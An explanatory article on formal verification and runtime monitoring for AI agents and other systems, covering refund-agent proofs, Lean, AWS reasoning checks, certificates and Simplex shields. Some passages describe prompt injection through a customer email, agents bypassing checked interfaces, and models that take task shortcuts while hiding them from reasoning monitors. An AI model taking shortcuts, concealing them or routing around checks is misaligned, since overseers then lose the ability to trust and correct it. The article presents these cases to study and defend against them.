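1. Every step of M satisfies its safety rule, for every possible sequence of actions.
2. M and I start in matching states. Here, M's total is zero and I's list of payments is empty.
3. Whenever M and I are in matching states and I takes a step, M can take a step with the same action that produces a matching event and ends in a matching state.
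4. If a step of M is safe, the matching step of I is safe too.

It follows that I is safe at every step. M and I start in matching states. For any sequence of actions the AI might choose, we can use statement 3 to build, step by step, a run of M that follows the same actions. Every step of that run is safe by statement 1, so every step of I is safe by statement 4. The argument doesn't depend on how the AI chose its actions, so a more capable AI can't weaken it.

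Computer scientists call the relation between M and I "refinement." It lets engineers prove safety for the small description M, where the proof is easy. If the shop later replaces its list of payments with a faster database, the programmers have to redo the matching but not the safety proof for M.

The theorem covers the deployed system only under an assumption that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which means that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the checked interface. If the shop also gives its agent a general database tool, the agent could write a £5,000 refund straight into the payments table, and the theorem about the refund code would still be true. A short list of specific actions therefore allows a strong guarantee, while an action such as "run any command" allows almost none.

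Moon and Varshney recommend closing other routes with a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. But engineers usually only test and inspect sandboxes, which also depend on the operating system. Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let users gain unauthorized privileges, went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

Their proof also leaves out simultaneous requests. If two refunds of £150 on one order arrive at the same moment, both copies of the code may read a total of zero before either records its payment, and the customer gets £300.

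Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a small framework for connecting language models to tools, with an interface of four kinds of action. They proved that an agent can read files only in a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs for two example agents, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, and Dafny checked each path through the code in about two seconds. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for a framework with dozens of actions. The proof also does not extend to the running program, because Dafny translates the verified code into Python, and the researchers tested the Python code but did not prove it correct. In one setting, a specification passed all the automatic checks although part of its safety rule was trivially true.

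### VeriGuard and CaMeL

In VeriGuard, a 2025 system that also adds precise checks to agents, a language model writes the policy code and a verifier checks it. For the shop, this code might be a function that receives a refund request and returns yes or no. A refinement proof would establish that the payment software calls this function before every payment, but a proof about the function alone does not.

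CaMeL runs the agent's plan in an interpreter that tracks where each piece of information came from. Suppose a customer's email contains hidden instructions to send a £50 refund to a stranger's bank account. The £200 rule would allow the payment, but CaMeL can block it because the account number came from an email. The shop could combine the two ideas by proving that its code pays refunds only to the account in its own records.

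### What such proofs used to cost

Engineers have been able to prove ordinary software correct for decades, but few companies could afford it. The original proof of the seL4 microkernel, published in 2009, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, verification cost about $460 per line of C, which is far too much for refund software that changes every month.

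Language models are well suited to this work because a proof assistant rejects invalid proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it doesn't matter if a model sometimes writes nonsense, because it can try again. Kleppmann expected AI to make formal verification mainstream and the difficulty to move to writing the specification.

Verification costs fell within a year. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), AI agents proved about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code, with Claude Opus 4.6 completing most of the proofs. The estimated cost was a few dollars per line of code, roughly a hundredth of the seL4 figure. The comparison is somewhat unfair to seL4, because its developers had to work out much of their method and because a cipher with a published standard is easier to specify than an operating system.

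*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) is a closer comparison because it also concerns an operating-system kernel. Agents used the proof assistant Rocq to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. One reason is that the xv6 proof covers the compiled kernel's bytes, running on several processors with interrupts and power cuts, whereas the original seL4 proof covered only the C code. The agents also found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

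### Claude and 123 open-source libraries

Google's OSS-Fuzz project looks for bugs in widely used open-source software by feeding it enormous numbers of generated inputs, a technique called fuzzing. Each library comes with small test programs that pass these inputs to it. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, used Claude to turn such tests into proofs.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 test programs across 123 libraries, every input smaller than 64 MB leads to a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer has written into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could cover them all. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*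 (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

Memory errors are among the flaws that attackers exploit most, so ruling them out is valuable. But a library can be free of memory errors and still not do its job, as with an image decoder that returns a black picture for every file.

The proofs cover compiled code running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and servers use x86 or ARM processors, and the same library compiles to different instructions on those. x86 is harder to model, but *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents an end-to-end proof for one Linux program on x86. Zellic and V12 believe it is the first of its kind.

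Published figures for the length of the Anthropic proofs differ. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives that figure in its headline, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion lines of Rocq. Even at the lower figure, the proofs are 900 times as long as the seL4 proof, and no human will ever read them.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

In November 2026 Google DeepMind used the AlphaProof Code system to verify part of Signal, the encrypted messaging app. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the system's agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. Press reports give six million lines or more, which is consistent with DeepMind's lower limit.

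*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks. Human experts decided what to prove, the agents wrote the proofs, and people had to review only about 1% of the codebase. If that means 1% of the Lean code, they still had to read at least 30,000 lines.

DeepMind also reintroduced two bugs that Signal had fixed into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, the system proved that the altered version was unsafe. This is good evidence that the specification can rule out real bugs, though two is a small sample.

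EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proof covers a compiled test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal, the library the app relies on. The proof therefore doesn't establish that Signal as a whole is secure. Any proof that such a protocol keeps messages secret must also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, because nobody has proved that they are. Nor would a proof stop a thief from reading the messages on an unlocked phone.

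### The trusted base, layer by layer

The trusted base is everything that a proof depends on but does not check. For the shop's refund code, this includes the £200 rule itself and the software on either side of the code. If the program that reads the model's text turns "£1,500" into 150, the customer gets the wrong amount, though still within the limit. An error on the payment side is more dangerous because it can break the limit. If the code counts in pence and the payment company expects pounds, a permitted refund of 15,000 pence becomes £15,000. The proof does not rule this out because it covers the code only up to the call to the payment company.

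Programmers write source code, but the computer runs the machine code that a compiler makes from it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that audiences who heard about GPUVerify, a tool that proves programs for graphics processors free of certain errors, kept asking whether anyone could trust the compiler. A student then built a generator of random test programs and found more than 50 bugs in compilers for OpenCL, a language for such processors.

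A proof about the machine code removes the compiler from the trusted base. The approach also works for programs in any language, since they all end up as instructions for the same processor. But a new version of the compiler can change the machine code, and the proof must then be redone even if the source has not changed.

Many programs depend on a runtime, supporting code that manages their memory while they run. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a version of zlib, a common compression library, that had a correctness proof in Lean. According to the results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs revealed no memory errors in the application code, but they did reveal two bugs outside the proof. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which the specification did not forbid. The other was a memory error in Lean's own runtime,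 which the proof assumed was correct.

**The machine model.** A proof about machine code needs a model that describes what each instruction does and, for a Linux program, what Linux does. The xv6 project found a bug in the RISC-V model it used and another in the tool that translates this model into Lean. Differential testing of the model against a real processor can expose such bugs. Models often leave out timing altogether, so code proved free of memory errors and wrong results can still leak a secret through, for example, how long it takes to run. *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, by Cryspen, a maker of verified cryptography, distinguishes such leaks, called side channels, from those two kinds of error.

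Lean uses a small program called the kernel to check every step of a proof. In August 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published a postmortem of a soundness bug in the kernel. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) lists the postmortem in its references. A bug that lets false statements through matters more when an AI writes the proof, because a system that keeps trying until the kernel accepts its work may stumble on the bug. Keles notes that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind, and that a separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate them.

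Lean accepts any statement labelled as an axiom without proof. If the shop's proof contained the axiom "staff have approved every refund", Lean would accept refund code that never checks for approval. The Ethereum Foundation therefore checked a company's announcement about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, against the Lean code. The proof relied on standard assumptions, such as a correct Lean kernel, but also on some specific to SP1, including that the mechanism connecting its separately proved parts works. A buyer who read only that SP1 had a Lean proof could easily have missed that last assumption.

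### An objection from 1979

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification was bound to fail in its primary purpose. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, criticise it, simplify it and use it in their own work. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody does this for them. They also pointed to practical difficulties. Real programs keep changing, many are very complicated to specify, and success with small algorithms does not carry over to large systems.

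Recent projects have weakened the objection about size. Although xv6 is small, people use the 123 libraries and the core of Signal's messaging code. Cheap proofs should also make software updates less of a problem, since an agent can repair a proof after each one, although a project would have to keep this up for years to show that it works. Gavran (2026) argues in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that interest has also revived because programmers no longer fully understand the code that AI writes for them and need another way to know that it is correct.

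DeMillo and Lipton maintain their position in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a response to OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. They object that proofs nobody has digested add little to shared knowledge, and that so many manuscripts will exhaust people's limited attention. This is a serious objection in mathematics, where people want to understand why a theorem is true. It has less force for refund code, because the shop wants the limit to hold and doesn't need an elegant reason.

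They also raise the problem of regress, since a program that checks proofs must itself be checked. In practice, engineers stop at a small checker that many projects share, which gives users many chances to find a bug in it. The Lean bug shows that such a checker can fail and that its users can discover the failure.

The 1979 argument remains strongest for the parts that no checker can judge, such as the definitions and the machine model. Keles points out that people trusted seL4 and the CompCert compiler partly because other researchers had reviewed the work and built on it, which is much the same social process, and that even these had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. The number of people able to review it has certainly not grown as fast.

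Keles would therefore drop the phrase "formally verified software" and always name the properties and the program. Ferreira's (2026) headline, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, illustrates the problem, since DeepMind proved only selected properties of one compiled program. Both Anthropic and DeepMind stated their limits and trusted bases, according to Keles, but headlines rarely include such details.

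There is a similar risk when AI finds bugs during formalisation. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider the bugs real and the result good news, but the fixes don't establish that the rest of the code is correct.

The shop can accurately say that if the code handles requests one at a time and the agent has no other way to pay, the total refunded on an order never exceeds £200 without staff approval. "Our refund agent is formally verified" would be a poor description of that result. Keles compares software to a car, in which the engine has a precise job but nobody has a formula for a good seat. The refund limit is like the engine, while understanding a complaint or apologising in a way that keeps the customer is closer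 to the seat.

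## Checking a model's reasoning step by step

A proof about the shop's payment code limits what an agent can do with money, but it doesn't show that any particular decision is right. For some decisions, the model can provide evidence of this by writing out an argument that a small trusted program checks step by step. If the program accepts every step, the conclusion follows from the starting assumptions, even if the model is unreliable.

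For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to check the answer. The check is the same whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess.

### A short proof in Lean

The proof assistant Lean extends this to arguments of any length. Here is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

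```
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines are the statement. If a is twice m and b is twice n, then a + b is twice m + n. The last line is the proof, where "rw" stands for "rewrite". It makes three replacements:

1. Assumption ha turns the goal into 2 * m + b = 2 * (m + n).
2. Assumption hb turns it into 2 * m + 2 * n = 2 * (m + n).
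3. Nat.mul_add, a library theorem about multiplying out brackets, turns the right side into 2 * m + 2 * n. Both sides are now identical, so the proof is complete.

If a model claimed that the sum is always 4 * (m + n), the same replacements would leave 2 * m + 2 * n on the left and 4 * m + 4 * n on the right, and Lean would report an error. No other proof could succeed, because the claim is false when m = 1 and n = 2, where the sum is 2 + 4 = 6 but 4 * (m + n) is 12.

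The rewriting command is a fairly complicated program, but nobody has to trust it because it produces a detailed proof, which Lean's kernel then checks. However, programmers can write "sorry" where a proof is missing, and Lean treats the gap as an extra axiom. Koomullil (2026), in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, therefore adds a second check, which lists every axiom a proof depends on and rejects the proof if it uses any beyond Lean's three standard ones.

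Once both checks pass, it no longer matters where the proof came from, unless the kernel has a bug. A reader still has to study the first three lines, because they determine what has been proved, but can skip the fourth.

### Famous problems in autumn 2026

AI systems now produce such proofs for problems that experts had failed to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving thousands of other notoriously difficult problems. Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

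Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve logic puzzles built from requirements like "A or not B or C" grows exponentially with their size. Many researchers had built on the hypothesis, so they had good reason to suspect an error in any refutation. But this one came with a machine-checked Lean proof, so sceptics had little to check besides the formal statement. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) adds that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which gave people an explanation of the result as well as a guarantee that it was correct.

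These results are strong evidence that a checker can verify a model's mathematics even when it is new to everyone. But both problems had precise statements long before any AI worked on them.

### An insurance claim

Some everyday rules are also precise enough to check. Suppose an insurer covers storm damage if, and only if, the damage happened at least 30 days after the policy began and the customer reported it within 60 days:

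covered ↔ (damage date − start date ≥ 30) ∧ (report date − damage date ≤ 60)

According to an insurer's records, a customer's policy began on 1 March, a storm damaged the roof 45 days later, on 15 April, and the customer reported the damage 5 days after that, on 20 April. A model answers, "You are covered." To check this answer, a solver assumes that the customer isn't covered and derives a contradiction with the coverage rule and the dates, so the answer follows from them.

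Suppose the policy really began on 1 April and a clerk typed the wrong month. Only 14 days passed before the storm, so the customer isn't covered. The proof is still valid, but its conclusion is false. A better solver wouldn't help, because the mistake is in a premise rather than a reasoning step. Somebody has to compare the recorded date with the signed contract. The proof makes this easier by identifying the three dates the decision depends on.

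The insurer also has to write the rule in both directions, so that the customer is covered if both conditions hold and not covered otherwise. With only the first half, the solver could confirm approvals but never refusals, because the customer might be covered on other grounds.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells checks of this kind for chatbots. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists insurance eligibility among the uses. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain the method. Language models first translate a company's policy document into logical rules, which staff can inspect and test. When the chatbot answers a customer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a claim.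 A solver checks whether the translations agree in meaning, and by default all three must. It then compares the claim with the rules and returns one of four main verdicts:

- Valid: the claim follows from the rules and the premises.
- Invalid: the claim contradicts them.
- Satisfiable: the claim could be true or false, perhaps because the customer didn't mention when the policy began.
- Impossible: the premises contradict the rules.

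An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%. Visitors can cover up to half the admission with credits, which are sold in fives and cost $0.60 for each dollar they cover, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough, and the chatbot says no.

Without credits, the cost is (37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75, so the chatbot seems to be right. With credits, admission is 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. Fifteen credits cost $9 and cover $15 of this, leaving $23.125 to pay in cash. The total is (9 + 23.125) × 1.1 = $35.34, which is just within the budget. The solver returned "satisfiable" and described both cases. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both older models, had approved the chatbot's answer with plausible but faulty reasoning.

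AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeats the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). In the research paper, An and colleagues tested 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each and compared the service with language models that judged the answers directly.

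| Result | Amazon's checks | Language-model judges, all three agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) | 366 of 1,131 (32.4%) |
| Other answers wrongly approved | 10 of 558 (1.8%) | 30 of 558 (5.4%) |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| "Soundness" in the paper's sense | 99.4% | 98.2% |

In the paper, soundness means 1 minus the fraction of all decisions that are wrong approvals. This is weaker than the usual meaning, that a verifier never accepts a false claim. A program that approved nothing would score 100%, and An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. On this test, Amazon's service approved only about one correct answer in seven. It made a third as many wrong approvals as the judges, largely because it approved less than half as many answers.

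The share of approvals that are wrong also depends on the chatbot's accuracy. In the test, 67% of the answers were correct. If 95% were correct, and the service approved correct and incorrect answers at the same rates as in the test, only 0.6% of its approvals would be wrong. An insurer could then send approved answers straight to customers, but staff would have to handle the rest, about 86% of all answers.

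Those results came from rules that nobody had reviewed. When people spent several hours correcting the rules for Ryanair's refund policy, the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. One correction fixed a conflict over passengers whom the airline had refused to let board. The translated rules granted them a refund but also denied refunds to anyone whose flight left without them. People noticed the conflict because the verdict was "impossible". The test included only 18 answers that should have failed, and people had used some of the tests while correcting the rules. Even if all 18 answers had been new, finding no wrong approvals would be compatible with a true wrong-approval rate of 15%.

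A chatbot can also use the verdicts to revise its answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers the service judged valid from 9% to 46%. Rewriting an answer until a checker accepts it could exploit the checker's weaknesses, but a separate test gives some reassurance. Of 14 questions that couldn't be answered from the source documents, the service eventually approved an answer to one, while the other methods approved answers to between 9 and 14.

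The checks take 5 to 15 seconds on average, work only in English and report problems without blocking the answer. They do not protect against hidden instructions in a customer's message. AWS warns that "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might count as valid if no variable records whether the note is fake.

The solver's guarantee doesn't cover the translation, and automatic translators make mistakes even in mathematics. *LeanSide*, the system that checks students' proofs in Lean, marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error. *FOL-Proof* (2026) tries to reduce dependence on the translator by using fixed linguistic rules to work out a sentence's possible meanings, and a solver to compare them with a language model's translation. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) shows that even after the solver returns a correct result, the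 model that reports it to the user can misstate it, especially if an attacker has planted instructions.

### Judged scores and proved arithmetic in patent analysis

Many decisions combine judgement with calculation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) separates the two when it reviews documents against an organisation's policy. A language model answers true-or-false questions about the document, and formal logic combines the answers.

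Koomullil's patent system uses scores instead of yes-or-no answers. A patent claim lists the features of an invention, and the system estimates how well a product's documentation matches each one. In a small example about computer memory, the features are a printed circuit board, memory devices mounted on it, and the arrangement of those devices into groups called ranks. Machine learning gives them scores of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.82. Their weights are 0.3, 1 and 2, so the weighted coverage is

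(0.3 × 0.90 + 1 × 0.87 + 2 × 0.82) / 3.3 = 84.2%.

Lean verifies this part of the calculation, including the rule that the ranks count as zero if the memory devices they depend on score below 0.65. Koomullil compares the system to a verified calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but not the numbers someone enters.

The distinction matters because a small error in a score can have a large effect. If the machine-learning model had given the memory devices 0.60 instead of 0.87, the ranks would have dropped to zero and the coverage to 26.4%. Lean would certify either coverage figure. The 84.2% is also not the probability that the product infringes the patent, since infringement normally requires a product to have every feature in the claim.

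Only the core coverage calculation has a complete machine-checked proof. For most of the other legal analyses, Koomullil gives informal arguments that Lean has not checked. The main case study is synthetic, so there is no court decision to compare it with.

### Certificates for single actions

Suppose the insurer's agent now asks a bank to pay the customer. A digital signature can show that the request came from the agent, but not that the payment follows the insurer's rules. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching to the request a proof that the payment follows those rules.

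The first step is to turn the rule into an expression that equals zero exactly when the rule holds. Suppose the agent must pay the account on file, and the amount must match a surveyor's estimate. With p for the account paid, r for the account on file, a for the amount and s for the estimate, the expression is

(p − r)² + (a − s)².

If the agent pays the right account £700 against an estimate of £500, the result is 200² = 40,000, so the payment breaks the rule. Squaring prevents a positive difference from cancelling a negative one. Addition represents "and", because two numbers that can't be negative add to zero only if both are zero. Multiplication represents "or", because a product is zero if either factor is.

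Calculations with several steps need evidence for each step. In one of Gabbay's examples, a table that certifies 2² = 4 must also contain 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1, with each result pointing to the one it was calculated from.

Cryptographic software then produces a short proof that the expression is zero. The certificate also names the rule, the action and the approved settings for checking. The bank can check the certificate without trusting the agent or repeating its calculations. Some proof systems can keep part of the data private, so the bank need not see the surveyor's report.

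This privacy creates a risk if the rule is incomplete. The certificate shows only that some private data satisfying the rule exist. If nothing ties the policy's start date to the insurer's records, a dishonest agent could choose any date that makes the claim eligible. The rule could require a date signed by the records department, but the department might still sign the clerk's mistake. Gabbay adds that a certificate doesn't show that the policy is wise or that the software translating it has no bugs. The scheme is still a proposal, and nobody has yet measured the resources needed to produce such certificates for real agents.

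### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this text, but it isn't a checked proof. A step may not follow from the one before, and the model may leave out something that influenced its answer.

A model's written reasoning is still useful evidence. Researchers at OpenAI report in *CoT Monitoring* that a language model was much better at detecting shortcuts in programming tasks when it could read another model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. A shortcut is a way of getting a good grade without doing the task properly. But *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

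Training can make a model's reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

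In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though the evidence comes from one small experiment.

A proof checker rejects a proof with a missing step, so a model can't deceive it by leaving one out. But a correct proof doesn't show why the model wrote it or what else the model did. An insurer might want both a checked deduction for the claim and a readable record to search for signs of misconduct.

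### Which answers can be checked

Most tasks contain something that a program can check, but it may be only a small part of what matters.

| Task | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Every step | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Plan a delivery round | Whether the plan meets each stated limit | Whether the list of limits is complete |
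| Decide an insurance claim | Whether the decision follows from the rule and the records | Whether the records are true |
| Summarise a report | Whether the quotations and figures appear in it | Whether the summary is fair |
| Diagnose a patient | Whether a dose is below a stated maximum | Whether the diagnosis is right |

Even in a precise task, some answers are harder to check than others. If a model proposes a delivery round of less than 100 km, a program can add up the distances. If the model answers that no such round exists, that answer needs a proof that covers every possible round. The chatbot's "no" to the park visitor was an answer of this second kind, and it was wrong because the chatbot had overlooked one combination.

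No agreed rule determines whether a diagnosis is right, a summary is fair or advice is good. Writing the argument in formal logic doesn't solve this. A model could take "this rash is measles" as a premise and correctly derive the treatment from medical guidelines, but a doctor would still have to examine the rash to confirm the diagnosis.

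## Monitoring the system in operation and falling back to a safe action

The warehouse vehicle has to act within a fraction of a second, using a network that hasn't been proved correct, on a floor that may have become wet since the last inspection. Its engineers can add a runtime monitor, a component that checks conditions while the system runs and intervenes when they are violated. The monitor only has to detect that the vehicle is about to lose the ability to stop. Because it doesn't have to plan a route or recognise a pallet, it can be much simpler than the software it monitors and much easier to prove correct.

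Fighter aircraft already carry such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a tight turn in an F-16, which fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

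### A switch that acts while braking still works

The best-known design for such systems is the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller does the normal work and needs no proof, so it can be a neural network or, as in the F-16, a person. A simple high-assurance controller keeps the system safe, though it may have to abandon the task to do so. A decision module switches to the high-assurance controller when the system gets close to danger, and switches back afterwards. In the warehouse, the high-performance controller is the vehicle's route planner, and the high-assurance controller applies the brakes fully.

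The switch must act before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 mph two feet from a wall, which hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid it. Engineers therefore work out the recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. On a dry floor with a person standing still, the vehicle is in a recoverable state if it is more than 1.6 m from the person.

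The decision module checks the distance only every 0.1 s, and the vehicle travels 0.2 m between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the usual remedy, a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long a time step lasts. For the vehicle,

switch point = stopping distance + closing speed × time between checks = 1.6 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.8 m.

If the person was more than 1.8 m away at the last check, they are now more than 1.6 m away, so braking still works. If the new check shows 1.8 m or less, the module brakes. Otherwise the same argument applies to the next check. The proof does not depend on the planner, so the manufacturer can replace the planner every month without repeating the proof. However, the proof holds only if the person was in view at the previous check, so it does not cover somebody who steps out from behind a shelf 1 m ahead.

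The cautious model assumes a wet floor and a person approaching at 1.5 m/s. The vehicle then needs 6.05 m to stop, and the gap, closing at 3.5 m/s, shrinks by another 0.35 m between checks. This puts the switch point at 6.4 m, but the network detects people only within 4 m, so the vehicle has to slow down. Even 1.4 m/s is slightly too fast, because the switch point is 3.95 + 0.29 = 4.24 m. At 1.3 m/s it is 3.9 m, which is just within detection range.

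The engineers also have to decide when the module hands control back to the planner. If it does so as soon as the vehicle could safely continue until the next check, the planner could then creep forward. After braking from 1.8 m, the vehicle reaches that state at 0.5 m/s, with the person only 26 cm away. A latched switch keeps the brakes on until a separate condition holds, for example that the person has left, which is also part of the temporal-logic requirement. Latching also prevents rapid switching back and forth, which can wear out machinery.

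Switching to the fallback controller early is safe but interrupts more work than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the description of the recoverable region as the main constraint on making the switch both safe and useful. One formula is enough to describe this region for brakes, but for several aircraft flying close together, it is much harder to calculate the region and to prove that the fallback controller always works.

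*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. Before the system takes the next step, the fallback controller must propose a complete plan that passes a safety check. If the plan fails, the system follows the last plan that passed. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided colliding with each other, even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

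### Shields for learned behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it may have to crash to learn to avoid crashing. A shield blocks dangerous actions both during and after training. It can give the learner a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, calculate the shield by treating safety as a game. The environment makes any move that its model allows, and the system answers with an action. The winning region W contains every state from which the system can avoid violations for ever, whatever the environment does. With g for the current state of the game, l for the latest observation and δ(g, l, a) for the state that follows action a, the shield allows a only if

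δ(g, l, a) ∈ W,

where ∈ means "is in". Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before anyone can close it again. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, long before the tank is full.

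In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise round a block without hitting a wall. The shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car had no crashes and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In a submarine video game, the shield prevented every violation of two safety rules without changing the learner's performance. Shielding did not reduce reward in these tasks, but they were small simulations for which the researchers could write down what makes an action unsafe.

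Engineers often have to estimate probabilities from data. Suppose a vehicle turns on a damp floor 20 times without skidding. The best single estimate of its skid probability is zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends to 17%.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from such intervals. Their shield keeps a budget for the remaining probability of a violation, and it allows an action only if

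worst-case expected budget after the action ≤ current budget.

Suppose the current budget is 5%. A turn has at most a 10% chance of leading to a wet aisle, where the vehicle needs a budget of 30%. Otherwise it leads to a dry aisle, where 1% is enough. The worst case is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 3.9%, so the shield allows the turn. If the data can't rule out a 20% chance of the wet aisle, the worst case is 6.8%, so the shield forbids the turn.

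The researchers compared these shields with others built from single best estimates, in two versions each of three simulated tasks. They took 10 to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. The interval-based shields met the required probability of safety but earned less reward when samples were few, and sometimes the data were too scarce to build a shield. The shields based on best estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety threshold with small and moderate samples. Each safety figure comes from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the tests can't confirm a very low failure rate. The proof is stronger evidence. It holds if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, which the researchers set so that this happens with 95% confidence.

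### Control barrier functions

Full braking at the last possible moment could throw a pallet off the vehicle. A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. It is a function h of the system's state that is zero or more when the state is safe. A filter based on it accepts a command only if

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. When h is large, it may fall quickly. When h reaches zero, it may not fall any further, so a system that starts safe stays safe. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to what the main controller requested. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind.

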